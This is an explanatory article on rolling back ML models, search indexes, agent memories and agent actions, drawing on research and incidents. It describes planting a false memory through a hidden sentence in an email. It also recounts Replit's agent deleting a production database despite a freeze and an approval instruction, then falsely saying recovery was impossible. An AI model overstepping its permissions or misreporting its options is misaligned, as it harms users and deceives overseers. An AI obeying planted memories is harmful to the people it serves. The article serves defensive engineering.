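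An operator can estimate r from ordinary prices. If a retrain costs $200 and a wrong prediction costs $1, r is 200, which falls within three of the four ranges. If a wrong prediction costs 1 cent, r is 20,000, and retraining is probably not worth the money. The exact limits will differ for other services, and so can the effect of a single setting. Sending 10% instead of 20% of cases to the new model gained 12,384 points on one stream and lost 2,945 on another.

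The most surprising result is on corrupted data, where rollback should be most useful. On the stream with subtle corruption, the policy rolled back about nine times per run but scored 25,819 points less than retraining at every detection. One reason is that its gates left it with fewer training examples. The corruption also lasted until the end of the stream, so a model that had learned from the wrong inputs never had to handle corrected ones, as if the courier's supplier never went back to kilometres. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the policy would perform after someone repairs the data.

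The policy did better on a stream with temporary corruption, where it narrowly beat the strategy of retraining at every detection, but the result reversed with a different type of model. The researchers also built a stream to compare the two kinds of hold with a fixed pause of 5,000 cases. In all 30 runs, the fixed pause was still blocking retraining when real drift arrived. The hard hold had ended 146 cases earlier, after the data became clean, and accuracy was 4.5 points higher. This shows that releasing a hold according to its cause can help, but not how often, because the researchers arranged the timing to trigger the problem.

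### What the score leaves out

The score counts every error equally, whatever its consequences. If a model approves a fraudulent payment, the score falls by one point whether the bank lost $10 or $10 million. A policy that makes 100 harmless mistakes therefore scores worse than one that makes 50 disastrous ones. The score also doesn't reflect whether errors fall mostly on one group of customers or come in a burst that staff cannot handle.

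Unnecessary updates can also cause problems that the score doesn't measure, since each one may require approval and disturb other software. Before the first artificial change, the three-response policy retrained an eighth to a third as often as the policy that retrained at every detection. On the stream with sudden drift, that meant 2 early retrains per run instead of 17. Some early retrains may have been useful, because the source data also contained real changes.

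Sadeghian and colleagues also measured the largest temporary fall in accuracy, which an average can conceal. Adding a canary to the policy that retrained at every detection reduced this fall on only 6 of the 13 streams, so it did not reliably protect against severe drops. However, their models were small classifiers working on tables of data, and a faulty language model can do harm in many more ways than choosing the wrong category.

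### Checking before release or after it

*Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compares a gate before release with rollback after it. A simulated two-armed robot practised putting a peg into a hole over 13 rounds of training. In three of the rounds, the researchers replaced the newly trained skills with copies damaged by adding random noise to the weights. They did this in four runs, so each method had 12 faults to catch.

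The gate tested the new and current versions in 30 fresh trials each, and admitted the new one only if its average reward was no more than 10% lower. It rejected all 12 faulty versions. This was almost certain, because the researchers had chosen a noise level that would cause a much larger drop. The measured drops were between 16% and 36%. The gate also rejected an average of 22.5% of the undamaged versions, with rates of 0%, 0%, 40% and 50% in the four runs. Some of these rejected versions may have been worse than the current one, since ordinary training can go wrong too.

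The rollback method released every version and restored the previous one if the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught all three faults in three runs and none in the fourth, an average of about 2.2 per run. In the fourth run, the measured drops were 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%, all below the 15% threshold. The method never reverted an undamaged version. But even when it caught a fault, the robot had already used the faulty skill, which could cause harm if a physical robot were handling a heavy peg.

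Both methods compare a new version with recent ones, so they can miss a slow decline. Five updates that each lower the reward by 9% would all pass the gate but together leave the robot with 62% of its original reward. An operator should therefore also compare each new version with a fixed older one.

The gate did well here, while the canary in Sadeghian and colleagues' tests often did harm. The difference may lie partly in how many updates were bad. Suppose a gate stops every bad update and 22.5% of the good ones, and a bad update does as much harm as a good one does good. If p is the share of updates that are bad, the gate is worth having when

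**p > 0.225 × (1 − p)**

which means when more than about 18% of updates are bad. In the robot experiment the researchers damaged 3 of every 13, or 23%. If a bad update does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the gate pays once about 2% are bad. A strict gate is therefore sensible for a medical system even if most of its updates are improvements, and it may be a poor choice for a service that needs frequent updates and can tolerate mistakes.

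### Reverting a small fine-tune

The decision is easiest when the old version is only hours old. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that fine-tunes small language models using records of their mistakes in deployment. In one trial, its first fine-tune of a model that sorts customers' requests into 30 categories raised accuracy from 84.9% to 99.3%. The second lowered it to 98.5%, and the agent went back to the first.

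The loss of 0.8 points may be partly chance. But the first fine-tune was too recent to be outdated, so the growth term in the break-even rule was close to zero and even a small deficit justified rolling back to it. If the agent was wrong that the second version was worse, it lost very little by rolling back.

Reverting was also simple because the agent starts every fine-tune from the base model instead of from the previous fine-tune. Each version depends on one dataset, so going back to an earlier dataset removes whatever the model learned from the later one. In production, the agent also rejects a new version if it fails more than two test questions that were previously answered correctly.

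Atreja and colleagues compared the agent with a process that retrained on all incoming records, including misleading ones. On school mathematics problems, that process's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 62.6% after the first batch of noisy records and finished at 64.7%. The agent removed harmful examples and kept the previous version whenever a new one was worse, and its accuracy rose from 75.9% to 81.2%. These are the developer's own results on artificial records. The paper's summary also overstates them by reporting that ordinary retraining degraded performance by up to 43 points. That figure is the final gap between the two methods on a trivia test, where accuracy under ordinary retraining fell by less than one point.

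### When a better part makes the whole worse

Retraining can improve one model but make the whole system worse. Wang and Machida, in *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems*, call retraining imperfect when it does not benefit the system as a whole. They tested a driving system in which one model estimates depth from two camera images and another uses those estimates to find cars. A new version of the depth model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. But the system's score for locating cars in three dimensions fell from 44.75 to 42.62, even after they had retrained the second model to work with the new depth estimates.

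The average concealed where the improvement lay. The new depth model was better within 10 metres and worse beyond 20, and most cars are far from the camera. A gate that tested only the depth model would have approved the update. In a second experiment, a text model improved from 86.9% to 87.3% accuracy, while the classifier that used its output fell from 92.4% to 92.1%. (The researchers changed the training objective in one case and the type of model in the other, so these were larger changes than routine retraining on new data.)

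Rollback also has to account for links between models. If the second model has learned to work with the first model's new depth estimates, the operator should restore both together and judge the result by how well the system finds cars.

Wang and Machida also compared retraining the first model as soon as it falls below its standard with holding it for as long as the final output remains good enough. In their calculations, which use assumed rates of failure and repair, early retraining usually kept the system above its standard for more of the time. Holding gave longer periods without a failure, which they consider more important in patient care. When retraining the first model had only a 10% chance of leaving the second one in working order, holding was better on both measures.

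## Restoring memories, indexes and other stored data

Models that work together usually also share stored data, and restoring an older version of a model does not change that data. When the shop restored Monday's version of its support assistant on Thursday, the customer memories, search index and caches still held everything the faulty version had written. For each kind of data, the operator has to find out what the newer version wrote, whether the older version can read it, and whether it can be trusted.

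| Stored data | What the newer version wrote | Can the older version read it? | Should anybody believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User memories and conversation summaries | Notes about customers, including its own guesses | Usually, because they are text | Only where somebody can check the source |
| Search index | Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning | Not if it uses a different embedding model | The documents are as true as before, but the old model will look in the wrong place |
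| Feature store | Inputs for other models, such as purchases per month | It accepts any number but may misinterpret it | Yes, if the calculation was right |
| Session caches | Finished answers and partly processed conversations | The answers, but not the intermediate results | Not the answers of a faulty model |

### Changing a format in two steps

Engineers who run ordinary databases have a standard way to keep rollback possible when a format changes. Suppose the shop stores each customer's return limit as a number of days and wants to store a final date instead. If a single release changes both the reading and the writing, the release before it won't understand the dates, and a rollback will fail. The shop should therefore make the change in two releases:

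1. The first release can read both formats but still writes days. The shop waits until every server runs it without trouble.
2. The second release starts writing dates.

If the second release has a fault, the shop goes back to the first, which can read every record. It can't go back any further without converting the dates to days. This approach adds a release and some delay. The shop also has to keep code for both formats until it has converted the old records and no longer expects to go back.

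This works for an AI system's memory files, feature tables and session records, provided the model, which does part of the reading, can also interpret both the old and new formats. If Monday's assistant has only handled notes in full sentences and the newer version writes "RET-EXC: Y", Monday's software will load the note without an error, but Monday's model may misinterpret it. The first release therefore needs a model that has passed tests on both kinds of note.

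Two problems remain even if the format never changes. Two embedding models can both produce lists of 768 numbers but encode meaning differently in them. A stored note that a customer may return her boots at any time can also be false, even though the system can still read it.

### Why an old model cannot search a new index

An embedding model converts each of the shop's documents into a list of numbers once, and the search index stores the results. When a customer asks a question, the model converts it the same way, and the software looks for the documents with the most similar numbers.

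Suppose each embedding has only two numbers. In the old model, the first number measures how much a text is about returns, and the second measures how much it is about delivery. In the new model, the order is reversed.

| Text | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Returns page | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Delivery page | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| "Can I send my boots back?" | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.8) |

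To compare two texts, the software multiplies their first numbers together, multiplies their second numbers together and adds the results. With the old model and the old index, the question scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 against the returns page and 0.26 against the delivery page, so the search finds the right page. The new model with the new index gives the same scores. But if the shop restores the old model and leaves the new index in place, the returns page scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26 and the delivery page 0.74. The assistant then uses the delivery page to answer a question about returns. The software doesn't crash, because the new index still contains pairs of numbers.

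Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, few of which correspond to a topic a person could name, and two separately trained models will generally arrange them differently. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (Shen, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect with two face-recognition models. The old model identified 59.34% of faces when it searched its own index, but the new model identified 0.0% when it searched that same index.

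The operator should first check whether the embedding model needs rolling back. If the fault is in the language model that writes the answers, the new embedding model and the new index can both stay in service.

### Keeping or rebuilding the old index

If the embedding model does have to be rolled back, recovery is easiest if the operator has kept the old index. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual upgrade: the operator encodes all the documents with the new model, builds a second index, tests it, switches the traffic and retires the old index. Keeping both indexes doubles the storage and the work of adding documents. Retiring the old one removes that extra storage and work, but also rules out a quick rollback.

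Suppose a marketplace encodes each of its 200 million product descriptions as 768 numbers of 4 bytes each. The index takes up about 614 GB, and a computer that encodes 1,000 descriptions a second needs 2.3 days to rebuild it. If the marketplace has kept an old index that it stopped updating two weeks ago, and 1% of the products have changed since, bringing that index up to date takes 33 minutes. Like a checkpoint, the old index is worth keeping for at least as long as a fault may go unnoticed. The marketplace also has to keep the descriptions themselves so that it can re-encode them.

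*Drift-Adapter* (2025) proposes avoiding full re-encoding with a small learned map that translates the new model's queries for use with the old index. It reports 95–99% of the search quality of full re-encoding, often with less than a hundredth of the computation. Zhao and colleagues object that this is the wrong comparison, because an operator who has the old index can keep using the old model. In one of their upgrades, the old model found 94.7% as many of the relevant documents as the new one, while the best of five kinds of map reached only 64%. A map beat the old model in only one of 15 pairs of models, and by a negligible margin.

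A rollback would need a map in the other direction, from the old model's queries to the new index, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. If the old index is gone, searching without a map may score close to 0%, so even a poor map could help while the documents are re-encoded. But the new index would still contain embeddings produced by the withdrawn model.

Another option is to re-encode documents as queries need them. In an upgrade, the old index nominates perhaps 50 candidates for each query, and the new model encodes any that it has not yet encoded and ranks all 50. After *m* queries with *K* candidates each from *N* documents, the expected share of documents encoded in this way is at most

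**1 − (1 − K/N)ᵐ**

With 50 candidates, a million documents and 6,980 queries, the calculated share is 29.5%. The measured share was about 25% to 27%, because popular documents turn up repeatedly. By that point, search quality in the upgrade just mentioned was almost equal to the new model's. Encoding 50 documents on one graphics card took 31 to 187 milliseconds, and users would have to wait for this.

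In a rollback, an operator could reverse the roles and have the old model rank candidates from the new index. This is reasonable if the new embedding model is only slightly worse, but useless if it retrieves the wrong documents. It also doesn't save any encoding in the end because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, an operator who wants to finish the change must eventually encode every document.

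### Training a new model to fit the old index

Shen and colleagues tried to prevent the incompatibility during training. While an embedding model for faces trains, a classifier tries to name each person from the embedding. In backward-compatible training, the old model's classifier, with its weights frozen, has to succeed with the new embeddings as well:

**training error = error with the new classifier + λ × error with the old classifier**

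where λ sets how much compatibility matters. In the two-number example, the old classifier takes a high first number to mean "returns". A new model that swapped the numbers would get a large error in the second term, so training pushes it towards the old order.

| Queries from | Index from | Faces identified |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | Old model | 59.34% |
| New model, ordinary training | Old model | 0.0% |
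| New model, compatible training | Old model | 67.23% |
| New model, compatible training | Same new model | 73.86% |
| New model, ordinary training | Same new model | 76.88% |

Without any re-encoding, the compatible model achieved 45% of the possible improvement, and a variant achieved 65%. But the last two rows show that even with a fully re-encoded index, the compatible model was 3 points worse than a model trained without the compatibility constraint.

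These figures are for a new model searching an old index, whereas after a rollback the old model searches a new index. One smaller test, on photographs of pedestrians, seems to cover that case, assuming its results table lists the models in the same order as the other tables. The old model scored 42.9 on its own index, 26.7 on an ordinary new index and 45.0 on a compatible new index. With a compatible index, an old model might therefore work slightly better after a rollback than before the upgrade, because the new index describes the documents more accurately.

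Compatibility can also fail. When Shen and colleagues changed the new model so that it produced no negative numbers, it identified only 17.73% of faces using the old index. A large change in the training objective did less harm, but the new model still performed worse than the old one. Compatibility also weakened slightly over successive versions. Using the first version's index, the second version identified 39.0% of faces and the third identified 36.1%, though both beat the first version's own 22.6%. An operator who may need to go back two versions should test that combination of model and index.

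Later researchers have mostly tried to avoid the loss of quality. Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, found that backward-compatible training can significantly hinder the new model. They instead prepare the old model by storing extra information about each item, which later helps a learned map convert old embeddings into new ones. *FastFill* (2023) also converts old embeddings with a learned map, then replaces them with ones encoded by the new model while the service runs. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) likewise re-encodes items during service to keep the new model's full quality.

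These methods make upgrades smoother, but they map the old model's embeddings to the new model's. After a rollback, the operator would have to map the old model's queries before searching the new index, and should test this before deleting the old index. For most operators who can afford the storage, keeping both indexes is safer, because a rollback then restores a model and index that have already worked together.

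### Features that can fade back in

A feature is an input that software calculates from raw data, such as the number of days since a customer's last order. A feature store supplies these values to models, both in training and in service. Suppose the marketplace starts measuring the time since the last order in hours. If it then rolls back to the old model, that model will interpret 48 hours as 48 days and treat a recent customer as inactive. The marketplace can prevent this by giving the new calculation a new name and continuing to produce the old feature for as long as a rollback is possible, though it must pay to produce both.

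The same applies to removing a feature. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta's ranking models use thousands of features, and that switching one off abruptly can make a model unstable. Meta has built a system that removes features gradually and lets operators reverse the change at any point during the removal. The system still calculates the feature but withholds it from a growing share of requests, usually 1% or 2% more each day. At 2% a day, the removal takes 50 days. If performance falls too far, the system can pause the removal or restore the feature by changing the configuration, without retraining.

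When Meta removed 50 important features at once, performance fell by 0.83% during the change. Fading them out reduced the drop to 0.37%. After abrupt removal, the model also needed 7 to 10 billion additional training examples to recover. By 2026 Meta had faded out 275 features.

Restoring a faded feature only partly reverses the change, because the models keep training while the feature fades. A model that has received a feature in only 30% of requests has learned to rely on it less. Returning the feature to 100% restores the old inputs but leaves the adapted weights, and the jump from 30% to 100% is the kind of sudden change that fading is meant to avoid. Di and colleagues measured the loss from fading but give no figures for restoring a feature. An operator who also wants the old weights should record the feature's share of requests with every checkpoint and restore the two together. The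 team saves money by deleting the code that calculates the feature, but after that, changing a setting can't restore it.

### Caches that keep serving the fault

A cache stores results so that the system doesn't have to compute them again. On Tuesday a customer asked the shop's assistant whether she could return boots after 45 days, and the faulty model said yes. If the shop caches common answers for a week, a customer who asks the same question on Friday, after the rollback, will get the same answer from the cache without any model running.

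The shop can prevent this by storing the model's version with each answer and using only answers from the version in service. Emptying the cache also works, but the sudden load may be a problem. If the cache normally handles 60% of questions, the models have to answer all of them instead of 40%, which is two and a half times as many. It is therefore safer to move customers to the restored version in groups while its cache fills up.

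Language-model servers also cache intermediate results for the conversation so far, so they don't have to reprocess the whole text before each reply. These results depend on the weights that produced them, so the operator has to discard them and let the restored model process the conversation from the start, which makes its first reply slower. The conversation may still contain the faulty model's promise, and the restored model may repeat it.

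### Memories that are readable but false

The shop's memory file contains both false promises and new addresses worth keeping, and customers may not know what is in it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2,050 stored memories from real systems, 96% of which the software had created without the user asking.

Attackers can also plant memories. One might send the shop an email with the hidden sentence "This customer has lifetime return rights", which the assistant might save as a fact. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record the origins of their information, describes how storing untrusted content turns an attack on a single task into a lasting problem. The planted sentence may have no effect for months, so a checkpoint can look clean and still contain it. Restoring last week's memory file won't help if the attacker planted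 the sentence a month ago.

Summaries make false memories harder to find. If the assistant condenses a month of conversations into three lines, it may keep the claim about return rights but omit that it came from an email. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion without its source performed worse than an empty memory.

Their survey covers agents whose behaviour depends on state from earlier interactions, and it suggests that few designers have prepared for such repairs. Of the 435 works that they examined, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it. Only 27 had any mechanism for rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what it cost. The 27 also combine three different things:

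- **Internal-state rollback** reverts a stored fact or a summary.
- **Workflow rollback** compensates for a task that an agent has partly completed.
- **External-effect rollback** tries to undo something like a payment.

A memory system needs the first of these, and an agent that acts in the world may need all three. The researchers chose what to search for, so the count is not an estimate for the whole field. But many of their searches targeted rollback and related subjects, so a wider sample would probably contain an even smaller share.

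They also tested seven systems on 15 tasks, such as logging a rollback or blocking an action after someone withdrew permission for it. Three systems that stored the full text of events completed 7 tasks each, although they retrieved the text in different ways. Two that stored only short extracted facts completed 4 and 3. A reference program that followed explicit rules completed all 15, but the researchers had written it for these rules. The test was small, but it suggests that better search cannot make up for information the system never recorded in a usable form.

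### Repairing the bad entries and keeping the good ones

Selective repair removes false entries without discarding everything written since the fault began. It requires provenance, a record of where each entry came from. For one customer the shop's records might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Written by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shoe size 39 | Monday's version | The customer's message |
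| B | May return boots at any time | Faulty version | The assistant's own conclusion |
| C | New address | Faulty version | The customer's message |
| D | Size 39, new address, no return limit | Faulty version | Summary of A, B and C |

The shop should delete B, check C against the customer's message, and rewrite D from A and C. Deleting everything from the faulty version would lose the new address, and deleting only B would leave the false promise in D.

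The version label alone is not enough to find every false entry. If Monday's restored model reads D on Friday and notes that it has "reminded the customer of her unlimited returns", the new entry will carry the label of a sound version. The repair therefore has to follow what the system derived from what, in this order:

1. Hide the suspect entries, and everything derived from them, before the restored model goes back into service. Ding and colleagues describe a method that works this way and republishes a derived entry only after validating it.
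2. Decide about each original entry, using its source as well as its version.
3. Rebuild the derived entries from sources that are known to be good.
4. Remove the copies. A deleted memory can survive in summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and logs.
5. Ask about the deleted fact in several ways. Ding and colleagues cite research in which supposedly forgotten information came back when the question used another name or required several steps.

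The third step can be essential. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had stored the name of a website button as "Add to Private Task" instead of "Attach to Private Task". The error was in three memories: the original observation, a statement derived from it and a short answer. Methods that deleted all three still failed to produce the right name. The agent recovered when the repair also replayed the affected steps and had the agent look at the page again. This is a single worked example, but the problem applies widely because deleting a false fact does not supply the true one.

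Many operators will have no provenance records when they need them. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a way to search for the memories responsible after a system has behaved harmfully. It estimates how much each memory contributed to the behaviour, looks for entries that fit poorly with the others, and ranks suspect entries for removal. In two kinds of test, this substantially reduced the success of attacks. The method needs an example of the harm, so it can't find a planted memory that hasn't yet had any effect.

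*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious entries and reinforcing good ones, because bad memories are often entangled with useful ones. This limits the damage from a wrong guess about which entries are bad, but the system may still retrieve a weakened entry for some queries. An operator who knows that an entry is false should delete it.

Recording where memories came from can conflict with privacy. A log that nobody can alter is good evidence of a memory's origin, but if it contains the memory itself, the operator can't delete that memory when a customer asks. One solution is to keep only an identifier in the permanent log and store the text where it can be deleted.

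Restoring an old memory file can also undo deletions. If a customer asked the shop on Wednesday to forget her medical condition, Monday's file still mentions it. The shop should therefore keep a list of deletion requests and withdrawn permissions that isn't rolled back with the memory file, and reapply the list after every restoration, before the assistant can read the file.

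## Undoing what an agent has done

The shop's assistant can also issue refunds and send emails, which makes it an agent. Restoring an agent's checkpoint can save hours of work, but it doesn't reverse refunds, emails or other external effects. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey for the AI company Kore.ai in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did, and 42% reported losing revenue through agent failures.

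### Three levels of checkpoint

Agents usually run inside a framework, software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems for checkpointing agents and sorted them by whether they mainly restore the framework's record of the task, the working files or the whole machine.

| Level | Example | What the checkpoint saves | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
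| Framework's record | LangGraph | The conversation, intermediate results and pending steps | Working files and running programs |
| Working files | Cline, a coding agent | Every file in the project folder | Running programs, installed software and files elsewhere |
| Whole machine | E2B | The files and memory of an isolated virtual computer, including running programs | Anything stored outside that computer |

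LangGraph divides a task into steps and saves a checkpoint after each one. After a restore, it reruns all later steps, including their model and tool calls. Files that those steps changed the first time may stay changed.

The agent Cline saves the project folder after it edits a file or runs a command. The user can then restore the files, the task history or both. Hermes, another agent, also saves working files, but it skips any file larger than 10 MB and by default keeps only the 20 most recent checkpoints per project.

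E2B saves a checkpoint only when the developer's code requests one. Restoring a checkpoint creates a new virtual computer, and the original may still be running. Unless the operator stops the original first, two copies of the agent could continue the same task. If the framework keeps its record of the task on another server, even a whole-machine checkpoint won't include it.

### A refund paid twice

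Suppose a customer returns an $80 pair of boots and a member of staff approves the refund.

1. At 10:00 the framework saves a checkpoint, in which the refund has approval but is still pending.
2. At 10:01 the agent sends the request, and the payment service pays $80.
3. The framework's server crashes before it can record the payment.
4. At 10:05 the framework restores the 10:00 checkpoint.
5. At 10:06 the agent finds the refund still pending and sends the request again. The payment service pays another $80.

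The shop could instead mark the refund as paid before sending the request. But after a crash between those two steps, the restored agent would skip the payment, and the customer would not get her money. Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 tasks that involved payments, messages or changes to online resources. Recovery failed in 90 tasks when the agent acted before recording the action, and in 93 when it recorded the action first. Changing the order therefore only replaced one error with another. The researchers always placed the crash between the two steps, so these rates do not predict how often a real service would fail.

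The usual solution is a fixed request identifier. The shop's software labels the request "refund-7731", and the payment service keeps a list of the identifiers it has processed. If another request has the same identifier, the service returns the first receipt without paying again.

This works only if both requests carry the same identifier. An ordinary program can repeat its request exactly, but a language model writes the request again and may change it. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes up a random reference number for a $500 transfer. After a crash and a restore, the agent makes up a different number, so the bank treats the second request as a new transfer and the recipient gets $1,000. Setting the model's temperature to zero does not reliably prevent this, because rounding differences on GPUs can still change the text.

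Zheng and colleagues tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running on the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that checked for repeated reference numbers. All 10 restores led to a duplicate action, compared with none in 10 runs without a checkpoint. The test was small, used one model and placed the checkpoint just before the irreversible action, but it shows that the bank's check is not enough if the model chooses the reference number.

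Ordinary code should therefore create the identifier, save it before the agent sends the request, and attach it without the model's help. The number of the staff approval works better as the identifier than a fingerprint of the request's text or the order number alone, since each approval should lead to one payment. A text fingerprint would change if the agent reworded "refund for boots" as "boots refund", and the order number would block a genuine second refund for socks from the same order. The payment service also has to store the identifier for as long as the shop might restore an old checkpoint. If it deletes identifiers after 24 hours, a restore three days later can still cause a second payment.

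Developers can't yet rely on their framework to handle this. Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found that none ensured each tool action happened exactly once. CrewAI users had reported repeated emails, and n8n users had reported repeated charges. In Cursor, undoing one agent's work could also revert the work of unrelated agents. These reports don't show how common the problems are, but they come from many products.

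Zheng and colleagues propose placing a checker between the agent and its tools. The checker logs each irreversible action. After a restore, a second language model compares new requests with the log. If only the reference number has changed, the checker returns the earlier result without repeating the action. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the request until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of the task. The researchers have not built this system, and the second model could make errors, for example by mistaking a second genuine $80 refund to the same customer for a duplicate. A fixed identifier is simpler where a service accepts one, so the checker would be most useful for services that don't.

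### Five ways a faithful restore can go wrong

Wu and colleagues describe five failures that can occur even when a system restores every part of a checkpoint correctly:

1. Missing state: the checkpoint omits something the agent needs. For example, the agent's record shows that a configuration file passed its checks, but the file has since reverted to an unchecked version.
2. Mixed moments: the checkpoint covers all the relevant parts, but they come from different times. The conversation includes a successful test, while the restored code dates from before the repair that made the test succeed.
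3. Changed world: the agent restores a mailing list for confidential documents, but somebody on the list has since left the company.
4. Different replay: the agent repeats a step and gets another result. A random selection of tests might find a fault the first time and miss it the second time, so a faulty program passes.
5. Forgotten effect: the restore removes the agent's record of something it did outside the system. This can cause a double refund, or leave something that nobody is tracking. An agent might create an access key, lose the record of it and create another, while the first key still works.

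To measure how often these failures happen, the researchers ran 347 tasks from two sets of agent tests on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. They restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run and re-executed the relevant later steps. The table gives the percentage of runs with each failure. The figures for individual systems are calculated from the paper's counts.

| System | Missing state | Mixed moments | Changed world | Different replay | Forgotten effect |
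|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86 | 0 | 29 | 66 | 5 |
| CrewAI | 95 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 2 |
| Hermes | 73 | 69 | 13 | 63 | 3 |
| Cline | 82 | 72 | 0 | 79 | 1 |
| E2B | 0 | 0 | 16 | 50 | 0.3 |
| All runs | 67.2 | 28.2 | 11.4 | 67.7 | 2.3 |

E2B avoided the first two failures because it saves files and memory together, but replays still differed in half its runs. Hermes and Cline save files but can restore them without the matching conversation, which explains their high rates of mixed moments. The systems save checkpoints at different times, so the table is not a ranking of their safety.

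The high rates may overstate the harm, because Wu and colleagues counted any difference that could change the outcome of the task, and a different outcome is not always a worse one. The low rate of forgotten effects is a poor guide for the shop, because most test tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments. An agent that issues refunds all day has many more opportunities to repeat one.

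Attackers can also trigger these failures deliberately. In three demonstrations, attacks released malicious code that appeared to have passed a security check, forwarded private email without authorisation, and caused a payment to be made twice. The researchers then chose 30 of the failures they had confirmed and exploited all of them.

Developers can reduce some of the risk by making the agent's records more specific. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 references whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the checkpoint, including 222 uses of "now". If the shop's agent notes that a customer "can return the boots now", the note may be false when the checkpoint is restored two weeks later, whereas "can return the boots until 14 May" would still be accurate. Clear instructions about the order of steps and the conditions for success also make a replay less likely to take a different path.

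### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Before an agent takes an action with external effects, the operator has to decide how to handle a mistake. The right control depends on what someone could do about the mistake afterwards.

| Kind of action | Example | What can be done afterwards | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Editing the returns page | Put the old page back | Delayed commitment |
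| Compensable | Charging a customer | Refund the charge | A compensating action |
| Irreversible | Emailing a secret to a stranger | Limit the damage | Approval beforehand |

Asking a person to approve every action would be slow and expensive. Approval is worth its cost when

**p × h > c**

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong and the reviewer would stop it, *h* is the harm that would remain after any reversal or compensation, and *c* is the cost of the review. Suppose a review costs $1. If the agent wrongly charges one customer in 100, and each mistake still costs $5 in fees and staff time after the refund, approval saves only 5 cents per charge. But if one in 10,000 emails with customer data goes to the wrong person, and each such mistake costs $50,000, approval saves $5 per email. For an edit that the shop can reverse before anyone sees it, *h* is close to zero.

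Delayed commitment means letting the agent prepare a change without putting it into effect. The agent edits a copy of the returns page, and the shop checks it before publishing. The same method can make an irreversible action reversible for a while. If an email waits in an outbox for ten minutes, staff or software can still delete it, but the delay helps only if one of them checks the outbox. The delay is unsuitable for urgent messages, such as a login code that expires after five minutes.

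A compensating action offsets an effect without erasing it. A refund, for example, returns a customer's money, but she may already have paid an overdraft fee. To issue the refund, the shop needs the number of the original payment, so it should keep that number in a log outside the agent's checkpoint. The compensating action also needs its own fixed identifier, or a crash during recovery could cause a second refund.

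When a task has several steps, it is usually best to compensate for them in reverse order. Suppose a shop's agent reserves the last pair of boots, charges the customer and books a courier. The shop should cancel the courier, refund the customer and then release the boots. If it released the boots first, another customer might buy a pair that was already on its way to somebody else.

Approval has to cover the exact action, including the recipient and the amount, and it should work only once. Zheng and colleagues showed that a restored agent could reuse a one-time approval if the receiving service checked only that the approval was genuine. When the service kept its own list of used approvals, it rejected every attempt at reuse. This list must stay outside the agent's recovery boundary, like the shop's list of deletion requests.

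### The database that Replit's agent deleted

An action can also change category. Deleting a database is reversible only until the last good backup expires. The operator may not know whether it is still reversible. This happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, while he was testing Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs apps from written instructions.

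*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", although Lemkin had told it not to proceed without human approval. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

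The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* reproduces Lemkin's 18 July post, which says "the rollback did work". Nolan also reports that Lemkin recovered the data, but not whether he checked every record. The AI Incident Database, which carries The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), still describes the incident as a "Loss of Production Data". That description is misleading if readers take it to mean the loss was permanent.

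Lemkin could have found the right answer in Replit's documentation, which, according to The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*, already explained that a rollback also reverted database changes and the conversation with the AI. An agent's claim about its own recovery options is only generated text, and the agent may call recovery impossible when it is possible, or possible when it isn't. An operator should check the list of backups and try a restore, preferably into a separate copy.

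The freeze failed because the agent evidently still had permission to delete data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. He also offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). Separating the databases is a form of delayed commitment, since the agent can make its mistakes in development before the customer publishes anything.

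It also means customers now have two recovery procedures to learn. Replit's *Data recovery* explains that agent checkpoints restore the development database, while customers restore the production database to a chosen point in time. The production database and the app's code are restored separately, so customers who need both have to match the two points in time themselves and publish the app again. The production history goes back 7 days on the Core plan and 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans, so a Core customer who discovers a deletion on the eighth day may be unable to recover the data.

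### What a restored agent should remember

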